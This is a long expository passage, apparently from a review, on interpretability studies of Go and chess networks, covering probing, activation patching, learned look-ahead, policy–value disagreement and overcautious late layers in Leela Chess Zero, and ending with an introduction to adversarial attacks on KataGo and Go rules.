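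The full search began to pass the behavioural tests before the policy network did. Results on both the tests and the probes improved about halfway through training or later, and the tests showed gains first. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers a pattern and the network then learns it by imitation. This is some evidence that imitation, and not only the value head, shapes the network's body. It is not decisive, because better searches also produce better games, and the value head learns from the results of those games at the same time. They also dated the start of learning by a 5 percent improvement in each measure, and a probe may need a stronger signal than a behavioural test to show such a gain.

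They did not test whether the boards where the program fails to represent a pattern are also the boards where it fails to use that pattern. A causal test of that kind exists for Go.

### Ladders in Go

A ladder is a long forced sequence in Go. The attacker threatens to capture some stones, the defender extends them to escape, and the attacker threatens again, so that the stones zigzag across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses all the stones in the ladder. If the path already contains one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, the defender can connect to it and escape.

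*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) examines how Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, handles ladders without search. The researchers made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether there was a ladder breaker. The policy gave the move that continues the ladder a geometric mean probability of 39.7 percent without a breaker and 3.4 percent with one.

They then used activation patching. The network has 40 blocks, and each block outputs 256 channels, which are grids of numbers the size of the board. Copying channel 118 from the run with a breaker into the run without one, in the first five blocks only, produced 79.9 percent of the full change in log probability, enough to lower the probability of the ladder move from 39.7 to about 5.6 percent. The next most important channel produced 15.7 percent. Information can move only two points per block, so on some boards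 the judgement forms about as early as it could.

This experiment avoids part of the shared-body problem because it shows that the policy uses the information. The information also distinguishes good moves from bad ones, which a general estimate of who is ahead cannot do. But the information concerns the result of a local fight, not of the game, so a network whose objective was to capture as many stones as possible would need the same channel.

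The network also has information about the whole game. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* infers from the value head's weights that the body stores this information in checkerboard patterns, with evidence for a win and evidence for a loss on alternating points. Copying these patterns from a winning position into a losing one, early enough in the network for later blocks to respond, would test whether the policy depends on who is ahead. If it does, the policy should start to play more safely.

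A comment on the post describes the nearest thing to the policy-only control, a small Go network trained only to predict human players' next moves, with no training on results or scores. One of its layers developed a pattern that a Go player would recognize as predicted territory. Territory largely decides who wins, so a network can learn information about the result just by learning to predict moves. The commenter thinks this helps explain why AlphaGo Zero gained so much from a shared body. However, the network imitated humans rather than a search, the evidence is a visualization without measurements, and nobody checked whether the network used the pattern to choose its moves.

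The commenter also recalls an informal experiment with komi. Leela Zero trained only with the player to move giving or receiving 7.5 points, but its input allows values in between. A network that compared the expected margin with the komi should handle those values sensibly. The commenter remembers that many networks did so reasonably well, but that some of the later and larger ones gave nonsensical outputs. Those networks may have learned separate responses for the two komi values used in training.

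How much a probe finds also depends on the network's architecture. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two Go networks on the same million human games, then froze them and trained a new output on each to predict whether a ladder would succeed. The predictions were right 59 percent of the time for the purely convolutional network and 80 percent for the one that also had transformer blocks, which can relate distant points directly. Ju and colleagues counted every uncertain prediction as wrong, so the 59 percent score does not show that the convolutional network contained almost no information about ladders.

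### When policy and value disagree

If a policy chose moves by their expected results, its choices should usually agree with the network's own value estimates. Grupen and colleagues measured this agreement in AlphaZero. For each legal move, they ran the value head on the resulting position and gave the move a probability proportional to exp(v), where v is the estimated value for the player making the move. They then calculated the KL divergence between AlphaZero's policy and these value-based probabilities. A higher divergence means less agreement.

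The measure is hard to interpret because it also rises when a policy merely concentrates its probability on fewer moves. For example, in a position with five legal moves, a policy might put all its probability on one of them.

| What the value head estimates | Value-based probability of the chosen move | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen move wins and the others lose | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| All five moves win | 0.20 | 1.61 |
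| The chosen move loses and the others win | 0.03 | 3.42 |

Only the last row shows a contradiction. In the middle row the policy and the values are compatible, but the divergence is still almost four times as high as in the top row.

In larger games, Grupen and colleagues deliberately searched for errors by making AlphaZero play its least probable move at every turn and collecting endgame positions in which the value estimate was badly wrong. They found 10,241 such positions in 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe, with an average divergence of 1.41, and 52,768 in Connect Four, with an average of 0.975. Because these positions were chosen for their errors, the averages do not show how often the policy and value contradict each other in ordinary play.

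Individual positions in ordinary tic-tac-toe are more convincing examples of the value estimate contradicting the moves. AlphaZero played perfectly, but in about 4 percent of legal positions the squared error of its value estimate was above 3, out of a possible 4. In these positions, the network confidently predicted a loss when the position was won, or a win when it was lost. The worst errors were in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. In many of the positions with wrong estimates, the policy still chose the winning move.

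Because of search, these errors don't show in the games alone. Near the end of a tic-tac-toe game, even 25 simulations can reach finished positions, so the program plays correctly although its value head is wrong about the current position. Search also complicates the comparison, because the divergence uses the visit counts rather than the policy head's raw output. Some of the disagreement may therefore be between the value head and the search.

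Grupen and colleagues reduced the disagreement by using the value-based probabilities to choose some of the moves in self-play. They also added rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions to the training data, choosing the copies on which the value estimates differed most. The average divergence fell to 0.327 in the larger tic-tac-toe and to 0.425 in Connect Four. Accurate values alone did not reduce the divergence in ordinary tic-tac-toe, where a version of AlphaZero that started its training games from random positions learned nearly perfect values but had a higher divergence than the standard version.

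### Comparison with perfect play

Chess endgames with few pieces allow a direct check on moves, because databases called tablebases list the result of every such position under perfect play. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque (2021) compared Leela Chess Zero's moves with the tablebases. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Every test position offered at least one such move.

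| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes by the policy alone | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against bare king | 20,743 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against bare king | 8,596 | 5 | 0 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |

In these endgames, the strong network's policy behaves almost as if it had inherited the search's objective. It did worse with five pieces on the board. In a sample of positions with queen and rook against queen, the policy alone made mistakes in 1.86 percent, and adding a search of 400 simulations reduced this to 0.09 percent.

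Haque grouped positions by their distance from checkmate. For drawn positions, this was the distance after the losing move that delayed checkmate longest. The policy's error rate was highest at distances that few positions have, even when the mate was close. A policy that calculated consequences should find close mates easy however rare they are, so this pattern suggests that the policy relies on regularities from common kinds of position. However, Haque measured how common positions were in the tablebases, not in Leela's training games. With 400 simulations, the remaining mistakes in the endgame of queen against rook all came at long distances, as one would expect from a search.

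Haque also found positions in which the policy head was right and the value head misled the search. In one, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Advancing the white pawn to d4 wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws. The policy head gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability, 0.356 against 0.348. The value head scored the position after the king move higher, at 0.146 against 0.105 for the position after the pawn move.

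Searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations all chose the king move, so the program would have played better without searching. After the pawn move, both sides promote to a queen, and White then wins Black's queen with a series of checks. The search began to reach these positions at about 2,200 simulations. The value head correctly rated them above 0.99, and by 2,700 simulations the search had switched to the pawn move. In another position, with five pieces, the search was right for its first 36 simulations and then wrong until it had run more than 80,000.

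The policy can also be wrong where the value head is right. In a queen endgame, the policy gave a drawing check a probability of 0.107 and a winning check 0.097, while the value head rated the position after the winning check at 0.348 and the position after the drawing check at 0.007. A few simulations corrected the choice. Disagreements in both directions show that the policy does not just reproduce the value head's ranking of the next positions. It could still rely on its own estimate of those positions, since the value head evaluates each one in a separate pass, one move later.

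In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) made a similar comparison in Go, using an exact solver for endgame puzzles. In 22 published puzzles, White can win by half a point with perfect play. The policy of a strong KataGo network found a winning move in 58 percent of them, and a search of 100 visits raised this to 74 percent. On two larger sets of positions derived from the puzzles, the policy alone scored 94.3 and 99.6 percent, but many of those positions have between four and ten winning moves. When KataGo, using 500 visits per move, played out the larger sets against the solver, it kept the win in 90.8 percent of games from one set and all games from the other.

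The solver also identifies the move that gains most in its local area, which is always one of the winning moves. In one set of positions, the policy kept the win every time but chose this locally best move only 73 percent of the time. Husna and Müller take this as a sign that KataGo looks for any win and does not learn small differences between moves. That would fit an objective that counts a half-point win the same as a larger one. But a policy that picked winning moves at random would also miss the locally best one some of the time, so the result is weak evidence about the policy's objective.

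The strong network's success rate first rose with the number of search visits and then fell. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed below 40 percent for every move, and after 25,600 visits the search was focused almost entirely on a losing move.

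## Does a chess policy network look ahead?

To play a sacrifice because it wins, a network has to represent something that happens after the sacrifice. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues searched for such representations in a Leela Chess Zero network. Look-ahead here means representing future moves inside the network and using them to choose the current one.

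The network is a distilled policy in the strict sense, because it learned from the recorded searches of an earlier network. It is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2 language model. It keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each word or word fragment in its input. In every layer, 24 attention heads move information between squares. Each head computes a weight for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, and a large weight means that one square receives a lot of information from the other.

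The policy head scores a move using only the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve.

Many positions need no calculation, so the test used puzzles selected to require it. The selection started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and excluded those that a much weaker network of 390,000 parameters could solve. A puzzle was kept only if the weak network gave each of the player's moves in the solution a probability of at most 10 percent and the large network gave each at least 50 percent. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply a high probability, so that each puzzle had one clear line. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent, met these conditions.

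In one of them, White has a knight on f4 and a rook on d4, and Black's king is in the corner on h8. The knight moves to g6 with check, and Black's only reply is to take it with the h-pawn. The knight's move opened the fourth rank and the capture opened the h-file, so the rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves.

### From h4 to g6

For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues paired each puzzle with a position that differed by one pawn or piece. The change had to ruin the winning move, by the large network's evaluation, but barely affect the weak network's output. In the example, the change puts a pawn or piece on h6, between h4 and the king, so the rook no longer gives mate.

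They then copied one square's activations in one layer from the altered run into the original run. The square h6 mattered most in early layers, since the two positions differ there. In middle layers h4 became important, and in late layers so did g6, which the policy head uses to score the knight move.

Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move (the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by 1.88 on average, which would lower a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would lower a 50 percent probability to 37 percent.

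The timing partly fits a measurement in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which reads out the move probabilities the policy head would give after each layer. In the example, a rook move to c4, attacking Black's queen, had the highest probability from layer 4 to layer 8. The knight sacrifice's probability rose from 16 percent after layer 10 to 53 percent after layer 12, in the layers where the influence passed from h4 to g6. It then fell to 33 percent after layer 13 and made its largest gain in the last layer, reaching 71 percent.

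Jenner and colleagues patched attention heads one at a time and identified a head in layer 12, L12H12, as a carrier of this information. In 30 percent of the puzzles, the head's largest weight was the one that brings information from the third move's square to the first move's. They set that weight to zero and left the network's other 1.5 million or so attention weights unchanged. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a move's probability from 50 percent to about 18 percent. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

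In most puzzles, cutting this link did less damage, probably because the information has other routes. Sandmann and colleagues found one in a layer 13 head. They used puzzles in which the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer, but the network ultimately chose another move. Cutting the L12H12 link displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, compared with 5.8 percent for the head's strongest other link. Cutting the corresponding link in layer 13 as well raised this to 44.4 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the matching control.

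Other heads seem to compute what the later move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads, out of 360, whose attention follows the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. If the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from passing information out of the square where the rook landed, except back to the square where it started. The network could still represent the rook's arrival, but these heads could no longer carry information about what it would attack from there. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles tested, all of which had solutions longer than three moves. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

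Finally, they trained a probe to identify the third move's landing square. For the example, the probe gives each square y the score

h_yᵀ · Uᵀ · V · h_g6,

plus a constant. Here h_y and h_g6 are the activations on y and on g6, and U and V are matrices learned from 70 percent of the puzzles. The square with the highest score is the prediction. On the remaining puzzles, the probe was right 92 percent of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a network with random weights.

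Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three kinds of test on a rebuilt set of 23,601 solved puzzles, this time giving the network the preceding moves of each game. They found the same patterns, and the probe reached 90 percent.

### Longer lines

In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. In the original collection, the share was 47 percent. When the two squares differed, Jenner and colleagues found weaker effects throughout, and the special link in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined.

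Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined this dependence in the same network and extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The effect of patching a later square depended on how the landing squares of three successive moves were related:

| The player's move, the reply and the player's next move | Effect of patching the last landing square |
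|---|---|
| The reply lands on the square the player just moved to, and the next move goes elsewhere | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| The reply goes elsewhere, and the next move lands on the same square as the reply | Weak |

The ordering was the same for the third and fifth moves and roughly the same for the seventh. L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move's square in some puzzles. It mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in longer lines without checkmate.

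The seventh move seems to be close to the limit of the network's lookahead. Patching its square had a small effect, and a probe predicted the move only slightly better than a probe on a random network did. The seventh move is the last one in a mate in four, but *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that a newer and larger Leela network solved 71 percent of mates in five. This doesn't necessarily mean that the newer network looks nine moves ahead, because it runs again at every turn and can play a promising check first and find the mate later.

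Probes could predict the opponent's moves well, but patching the squares those moves landed on had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's own moves landed there too. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look worse. Either could be right, but a search that assumes best play depends on the opponent's replies, and causal evidence that the network uses them is missing.

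### Two candidate moves

A network could follow one promising line without considering any other. Cruz therefore looked for puzzles in which the network split its probability between two first moves, each with a predictable continuation, and found 609 such puzzles among more than four million. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more probable.

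This shows that information about two continuations can affect the same choice. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the move probabilities must add up to 1. If two moves have 50 percent each and an intervention lowers the raw score of one by 1, the other rises to 73 percent even though its own score has not changed. L12H12 also appeared to handle the two continuations separately, with little information passing between their squares.

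Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in the newer network. They approximated its layers with a large set of features, each of which responds to something fairly specific, such as a square that an enemy rook covers. For the two most probable moves in a position, they compared the 100 features that most influenced each move. On average, only 7 percent of the combined features were in both sets. In positions where the network clearly preferred one move, removing a feature changed the later features for the same move by an average of 67 percent and those for the rival move by 1.8 percent.

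The network most likely scores several moves in parallel and compares the scores only at the output. The architecture encourages this because the policy head computes each move's score from its start and destination squares. Such a network could choose well among a few candidates, but a tree search also shifts effort to another line when one gives a bad result.

### Recognizing a pattern

All these results might come from pattern recognition that happens to involve the squares of later moves. Suppose training had produced a rule that favours a knight check on g6 whenever the king is on h8, the h-pawn has to capture and a rook can reach the h-file. The rule would depend on information from h4, so patching h4 would weaken it. Some head would have to move that information to g6, and a probe could learn to identify h4 as the square that completes the pattern. The rule would also need the rook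 heads to establish that a rook on h4 attacks the king.

The best reply is that the network reuses the same mechanisms across puzzles. One head links the relevant squares in many puzzles with different pieces on different squares, which a separate rule for each arrangement would not explain. The same head also works at different distances into the future.

But a general procedure for calculating moves should not depend so much on whether two moves share a square or whether the line ends in mate. Cruz also built positions by hand in which either of two first moves led to mate in two, a kind of position the Lichess collection seems to lack. The network did not always choose one of those moves, even in fairly simple examples. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A few specialized mechanisms that the network reuses in many positions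 would explain the results better than either a separate rule for every pattern or a general method of calculation.

The selection of puzzles weakens estimates of how common look-ahead is more than it weakens the claim that look-ahead exists. Jenner and colleagues claim only that it exists, and they did not adjust their filters to the results. Keeping only puzzles that the network solved could still have favoured positions where look-ahead works. Sandmann and colleagues tested 5,597 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first after some earlier layer but the network finally played a different move. In 86 percent of them, patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95 percent of patches to random squares. None of these tests covers the quiet positions that make up much of an ordinary game.

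Evidence from other chess transformers is limited. Lin and colleagues traced a similar look-ahead computation in the newer Leela network, but in only one example. Monroe and colleagues trained a related network to predict human moves and found features on the squares involved in tactical patterns such as forks and pins. Those features could describe only the current board, and Monroe and colleagues call their analysis preliminary.

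### Look-ahead, search and goal

The knight sacrifice also helps to distinguish look-ahead from two stronger abilities, searching and having a goal. A network with look-ahead represents the rook's arrival on h4 and gives the knight move a higher probability because of it. A network that searched would also examine other candidates, such as the rook move to c4, allow for Black's best reply to each, and choose between the results. A network with a goal would judge all those results by the same standard, such as the chance of winning, whether a line ends in mate, the win of a rook or a drawn endgame.

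The experiments are good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions, but they do not show by what standard, if any, it judges lines. A network trained on a version of chess where giving checkmate loses would also need to detect that a rook on h4 leaves the king no escape. That information would have to make the knight move less probable, whereas in Leela it makes the move more probable. Training could have linked the information to the move's probability directly, without the network estimating the result of the game.

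L12H12's special role before checkmate is mild evidence against a single standard for judging lines, at least in that head. If the head estimated the game's result, it should respond to a line that wins the queen, and then the game, much as it does to a line that ends in mate. Separate heads for the two cases look more like separate signals, though later layers could still combine them.

Lin and colleagues did find features that track the value of a position. One is active on every square when the predicted value is above 0.8, and another when it is below −0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. But these two features are in the last layer and concern the whole position, so they may serve only the value head.

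One of their interventions comes closer to changing what a move is expected to achieve. In that position, White can give mate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. A black rook on f7 would defend the pawn, but Black's own knight on g7 blocks it. They took the feature that marks g7 as covered by the rook and copied it to h7, so that the network treated the pawn as defended. The probability of the mating move fell from 28.8 to 9.3 percent, although the board had not changed. The network's choice therefore depends on whether it represents the pawn as defended, which determines whether the attack works. A network that played only to win material would also need to represent this.

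We also can't attribute the look-ahead to imitation of the search alone, because the mechanisms that Jenner and colleagues found are all in the body that the policy and value heads share. To find a goal, researchers would have to change how the network represents a line's result without changing the line's moves. If the network evaluates lines by their results, the probability of the first move should change to match, whether the line wins by mate or by a slow endgame.

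## Why does a chess network reject moves that its training search would choose?

A chess network can compute a winning move and then play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* documents thousands of positions where this happens in the same Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied for look-ahead. It also compares the network's moves in these positions with those chosen by the search that produces Leela's training targets. This comparison is the closest existing test of whether a distilled policy follows the objective of its search.

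### Reading a move from every layer

The policy head normally receives the output of the last of the network's 15 layers. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers can instead feed it the activations from an earlier layer to see which moves it would favour if the computation ended there. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) applies this technique to an eight-layer chess network.

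The method makes sense because each layer adds to the activations it receives instead of replacing them. But Leela also rescales the activations after every addition, and the policy head was trained on input that had gone through all the rescaling. Sandmann and colleagues therefore passed each layer's activations through the remaining layers with those layers' contributions set to zero, leaving only the rescaling. They didn't train a small decoder for each layer to predict the network's final output, because this would have hidden the disagreements they were looking for.

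A program can play whole games with the moves read from one layer. In a tournament between such programs, always playing the most probable move, the ratings were as follows (the first layer is number 0):

| Policy read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14, the normal output | 2268 |

The last layer alone adds about 600 points, so it must usually improve the choice of move.

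In the first version of the paper, *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) asked whether the network refines its choice smoothly from layer to layer. Playing strength rose steadily, but the probabilities of particular moves often fluctuated sharply, and some correct solutions appeared early and then vanished. The current version tries to explain why those solutions vanish.

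### Forgotten puzzles

In one puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check and starting a forced mate. The policy favours this capture at every layer except the last.

| Move | After layer 12 | After layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen retreats to d7 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

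Stockfish rates Black almost five pawns behind after the retreat to c8, even though the retreat looks safe. Leela's own value head gives Black a 99.8 percent chance of winning after the capture and a 98.9 percent chance of losing after the retreat.

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct move ranks first after some earlier layer but not in the output. They filtered the Lichess puzzles for difficulty much as Jenner and colleagues had. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves in the solution a probability above 50 percent, to make sure it could finish the line once it had begun. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they compared with the 23,601 solved ones from their look-ahead tests. Forgotten puzzles also occur in four other Leela networks.

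In 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning the player's material falls below its starting level at some point in the line. Nearly all the solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, but the network chooses a quiet move in 68.3 percent of the puzzles.

Patching tests on these same puzzles showed look-ahead at work in most of them, which counts against the simplest explanation, that look-ahead fails. In the example, cutting L12H12's link from the square of Black's next move lowers the capture's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. Of four other heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead, two show the same pattern in forgotten puzzles and two show no visible effect. A probe can identify the player's next move with up to 79 percent accuracy in forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 percent in solved ones. Look-ahead may therefore be a little weaker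 in forgotten puzzles, but it is present and favours the correct move.

The value head also recognizes most of these wins, but only one move later. In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, it prefers the position after the correct move to the position after the network's choice. Its estimate for the puzzle position itself is much less favourable:

| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the correct move |
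|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

In the tic-tac-toe positions of Grupen and colleagues, the policy found a win while the value head predicted defeat. In this chess position, both heads miss the win, and the value estimate is consistent with the policy's mistaken choices. The value head's estimates for the positions after each move, weighted by the policy's probabilities, average a 23.0 percent chance of winning, close to its 21.6 percent estimate for the current position.

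### The search's choice

Leela's policy learns to match the search, which might not choose the correct move in a puzzle. If the search rejects the same sacrifices as the policy, the policy is doing what it was trained to do. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on every puzzle with the settings used to generate the network's training data, including the noise at the root. They stopped each search when further visits barely changed the distribution, which took a median of 861 visits in forgotten puzzles.

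On average, the search put 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move. This is close to the maximum, because the search also evaluates every other legal move at least once, which takes about 4 percent of the visits in a position with 35 moves. The correct move received the most visits in 99.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles. The network's policy gave the correct move a median probability of 16 percent.

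The search succeeds because it runs the network again on the position after each move. In the queen example, a single visit to the capture returns a near-certain win, while every other move returns a near-certain loss. The policy selects a move in one pass, before the network has evaluated any of those positions.

Training would therefore have pushed the policy towards the correct move if these positions had come up. They most likely never did, so the network probably failed to generalize from the positions it trained on. The comparison only approximates the original training targets, because an earlier network guided the searches that produced them. Those targets might have been somewhat different, but with 93.1 percent of the visits on the correct move, they would have had to be very different to favour the network's choice.

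The search's most visited move was wrong in only 49 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, usually because the value head rated the position after the correct move as lost. In almost all the others, the policy made a mistake that the search would not have made. These results count against the view that distilled policies share the search's mistakes even in unfamiliar positions.

The policy's mistakes also slow down the full engine. Sandmann and colleagues tested Leela at its normal playing settings, first with the usual policy and then with the policy read after layer 13, keeping the value head the same.

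| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles, usual policy | Forgotten puzzles, layer 13 policy | Solved puzzles, layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |

The first row shows each policy's choice without any search. The usual policy solves all the solved puzzles and, by definition, none of the forgotten ones. Leela Chess Zero's developers say in their wiki that the engine misses relatively shallow tactics for its level of play. This can happen when the policy gives a winning sacrifice a low prior, because the search then takes longer to examine the move.

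The first row also shows that in more than half of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move had already lost first place by layer 13, so the last layer does not account for all the forgetting. The last layer removed the correct move from first place in about 3,800 forgotten puzzles, but put it there in about 5,500 solved ones. It therefore helps more often than it hurts even in these difficult puzzles, which agrees with the tournament ratings.

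### Caution in the late layers

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves. To measure this, they used terms from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, such as the safety of the player's king. For each term c, they calculated how much a layer's policy would change it on average:

Σ π(m) · (c(s′) − c(s)).

Here π(m) is the probability the layer's policy gives move m, and s and s′ are the positions before and after the move. Suppose a layer gives 70 percent to a move that improves king safety by 0.2 pawns and 30 percent to one that worsens it by 0.4. The layer's preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.02 pawns.

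Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers leaned towards moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king. In the late layers, this preference weakened, and the policy increasingly favoured protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

That shift could be unrelated to the forgotten puzzles, so the researchers intervened on it using activation steering. For each term and layer, they found the direction of change in the activations that would make the network's final policy favour that term more. They averaged this direction over all 64 squares and 10,000 ordinary positions, then added or subtracted a multiple of the average in every puzzle.

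The best setting, applied after layer 13, made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent on puzzles not used to choose the strength of the change. Over the full set of 10,000 general puzzles, the network gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The same setting recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles in the separate collection, which was not used to choose the setting. Changes in random directions had much smaller effects.

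Steering also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles for which no layer had produced the answer, so it does more than recover solutions that the late layers had suppressed. These figures imply that the network failed roughly 450 of the 10,000 puzzles even though an earlier layer had produced the answer, which is about four in ten of its failures.

The test favours any change that makes the network more aggressive, because the winning move in a puzzle is often a check, a capture or a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues checked how well each Stockfish term distinguishes such moves from the alternatives. Terms that do this better tended to work better for steering, but three of the four safety-related terms worked better than this relationship predicted. A general preference for forcing moves therefore probably explains part of the improvement, but not all of it. The test does not show whether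 the steered network would also play better in ordinary games, and the 129 lost puzzles are a reason to doubt that it would.

Steering in an early layer gives more specific evidence that caution causes the forgetting. A change after layer 2 that made the network favor exposing the opponent's king more strongly recovered 240 forgotten puzzles from the general set. In those puzzles, the correct move's probability barely changed in the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in its log odds appeared in the last layer. The early change therefore mostly stopped the last layer from rejecting a solution already present in the middle layers, rather than strengthening that solution.

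### A habit or a sensible doubt?

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the rejected moves to a general bias against sacrifices. Training adjusts one set of weights to reduce the average error over all self-play positions. Giving up a queen loses in most of them, so the bias reduces the error. It then carries over to unusual positions where the sacrifice wins.

The late layers might instead be discounting an unreliable signal. If they cannot separate the middle layers' winning sacrifices from the losing ones, the policy matches the search best by giving all of them a modest probability, as with the ten lookalike positions earlier. A puzzle collection includes only winning sacrifices, so the same policy looks far too cautious when tested on one.

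The middle layers are unreliable. Layer 10's policy plays about 1,200 Elo below the full network's. In one of the solved puzzles, the policy after layer 9 gives 49 percent probability to a queen check on g1 that loses the queen, and the final output reduces this to 0.3 percent. The same kind of correction does harm in forgotten puzzles. To separate the two explanations, researchers could collect ordinary positions in which the middle layers favour a sacrifice and the output rejects it, then use a long search to count how often the rejection is right. If it is nearly always right, the late layers' tendency to reject sacrifices mostly reflects accurate evaluation.

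The evidence for a safety habit has other limits. Stockfish's terms only approximate whatever the network represents, and they describe the board immediately after a move, before the opponent replies. Sandmann and colleagues do not know how the network implements its caution. They ran the look-ahead and steering experiments on only one network, although they found forgotten puzzles in others. Leela Chess Zero sends a larger network to engine competitions, according to its *Best Networks*.

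### Which kind of inheritance fails?

Behavioural inheritance clearly fails in these positions. When the network of Ruoss and colleagues drifted, its slower moves could still win. Here, the policy puts an average of only 0.7 percent of its probability on other winning moves, compared with 28 percent on moves that lead to roughly equal positions and 46 percent on moves that leave the opponent better off.

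Informational inheritance is only partial. The network represents the next move of the winning line, but its value estimate for the puzzle position does not reflect the win. The 97.0 percent figure comes from running the network separately on later positions, so it does not show that information about the result was available when the network chose its move.

The causal kind is harder to judge. The look-ahead information affects the choice, because removing it makes the correct move even less probable, but something else outweighs it. If the policy prefers safety regardless of the result, it has acquired a goal that the search does not have. If it wrongly estimates that the sacrifice will fail, it may still be choosing by expected results. The low value estimates in forgotten puzzles fit the second possibility, but they would also be low if the value head were predicting the results of overcautious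 play.

Steering could help decide between these two explanations. Researchers could apply the change that restores the sacrifice and check whether it also raises the value head's estimate for the puzzle position. They would need to compare this with similar positions where the sacrifice fails, since the change might raise the value head's estimates everywhere. If the estimate rose only where the sacrifice works, the caution would probably be part of how the network evaluates outcomes. If the move changed but the estimate did not, the caution would more likely be a separate influence on the policy.

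## What do the defeats of superhuman Go programs show about their networks?

In the forgotten chess puzzles, a short search nearly always finds the winning move that the policy rejects. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found two weaknesses in KataGo. A search of a few dozen simulations per move removes the first, but the second remains at ten million. The first could have arisen in distillation, while the second must at least partly involve a misjudgement that the policy and the search share.

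### Groups, liberties and scoring

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is dead unless it can capture some of the stones around it first. The group with more liberties usually wins such a race.

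Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Under the computer rules in these experiments, the program removes dead stones only from areas that would stay safe even if the area's owner passed on every turn. Each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point in a region that touches only their stones.

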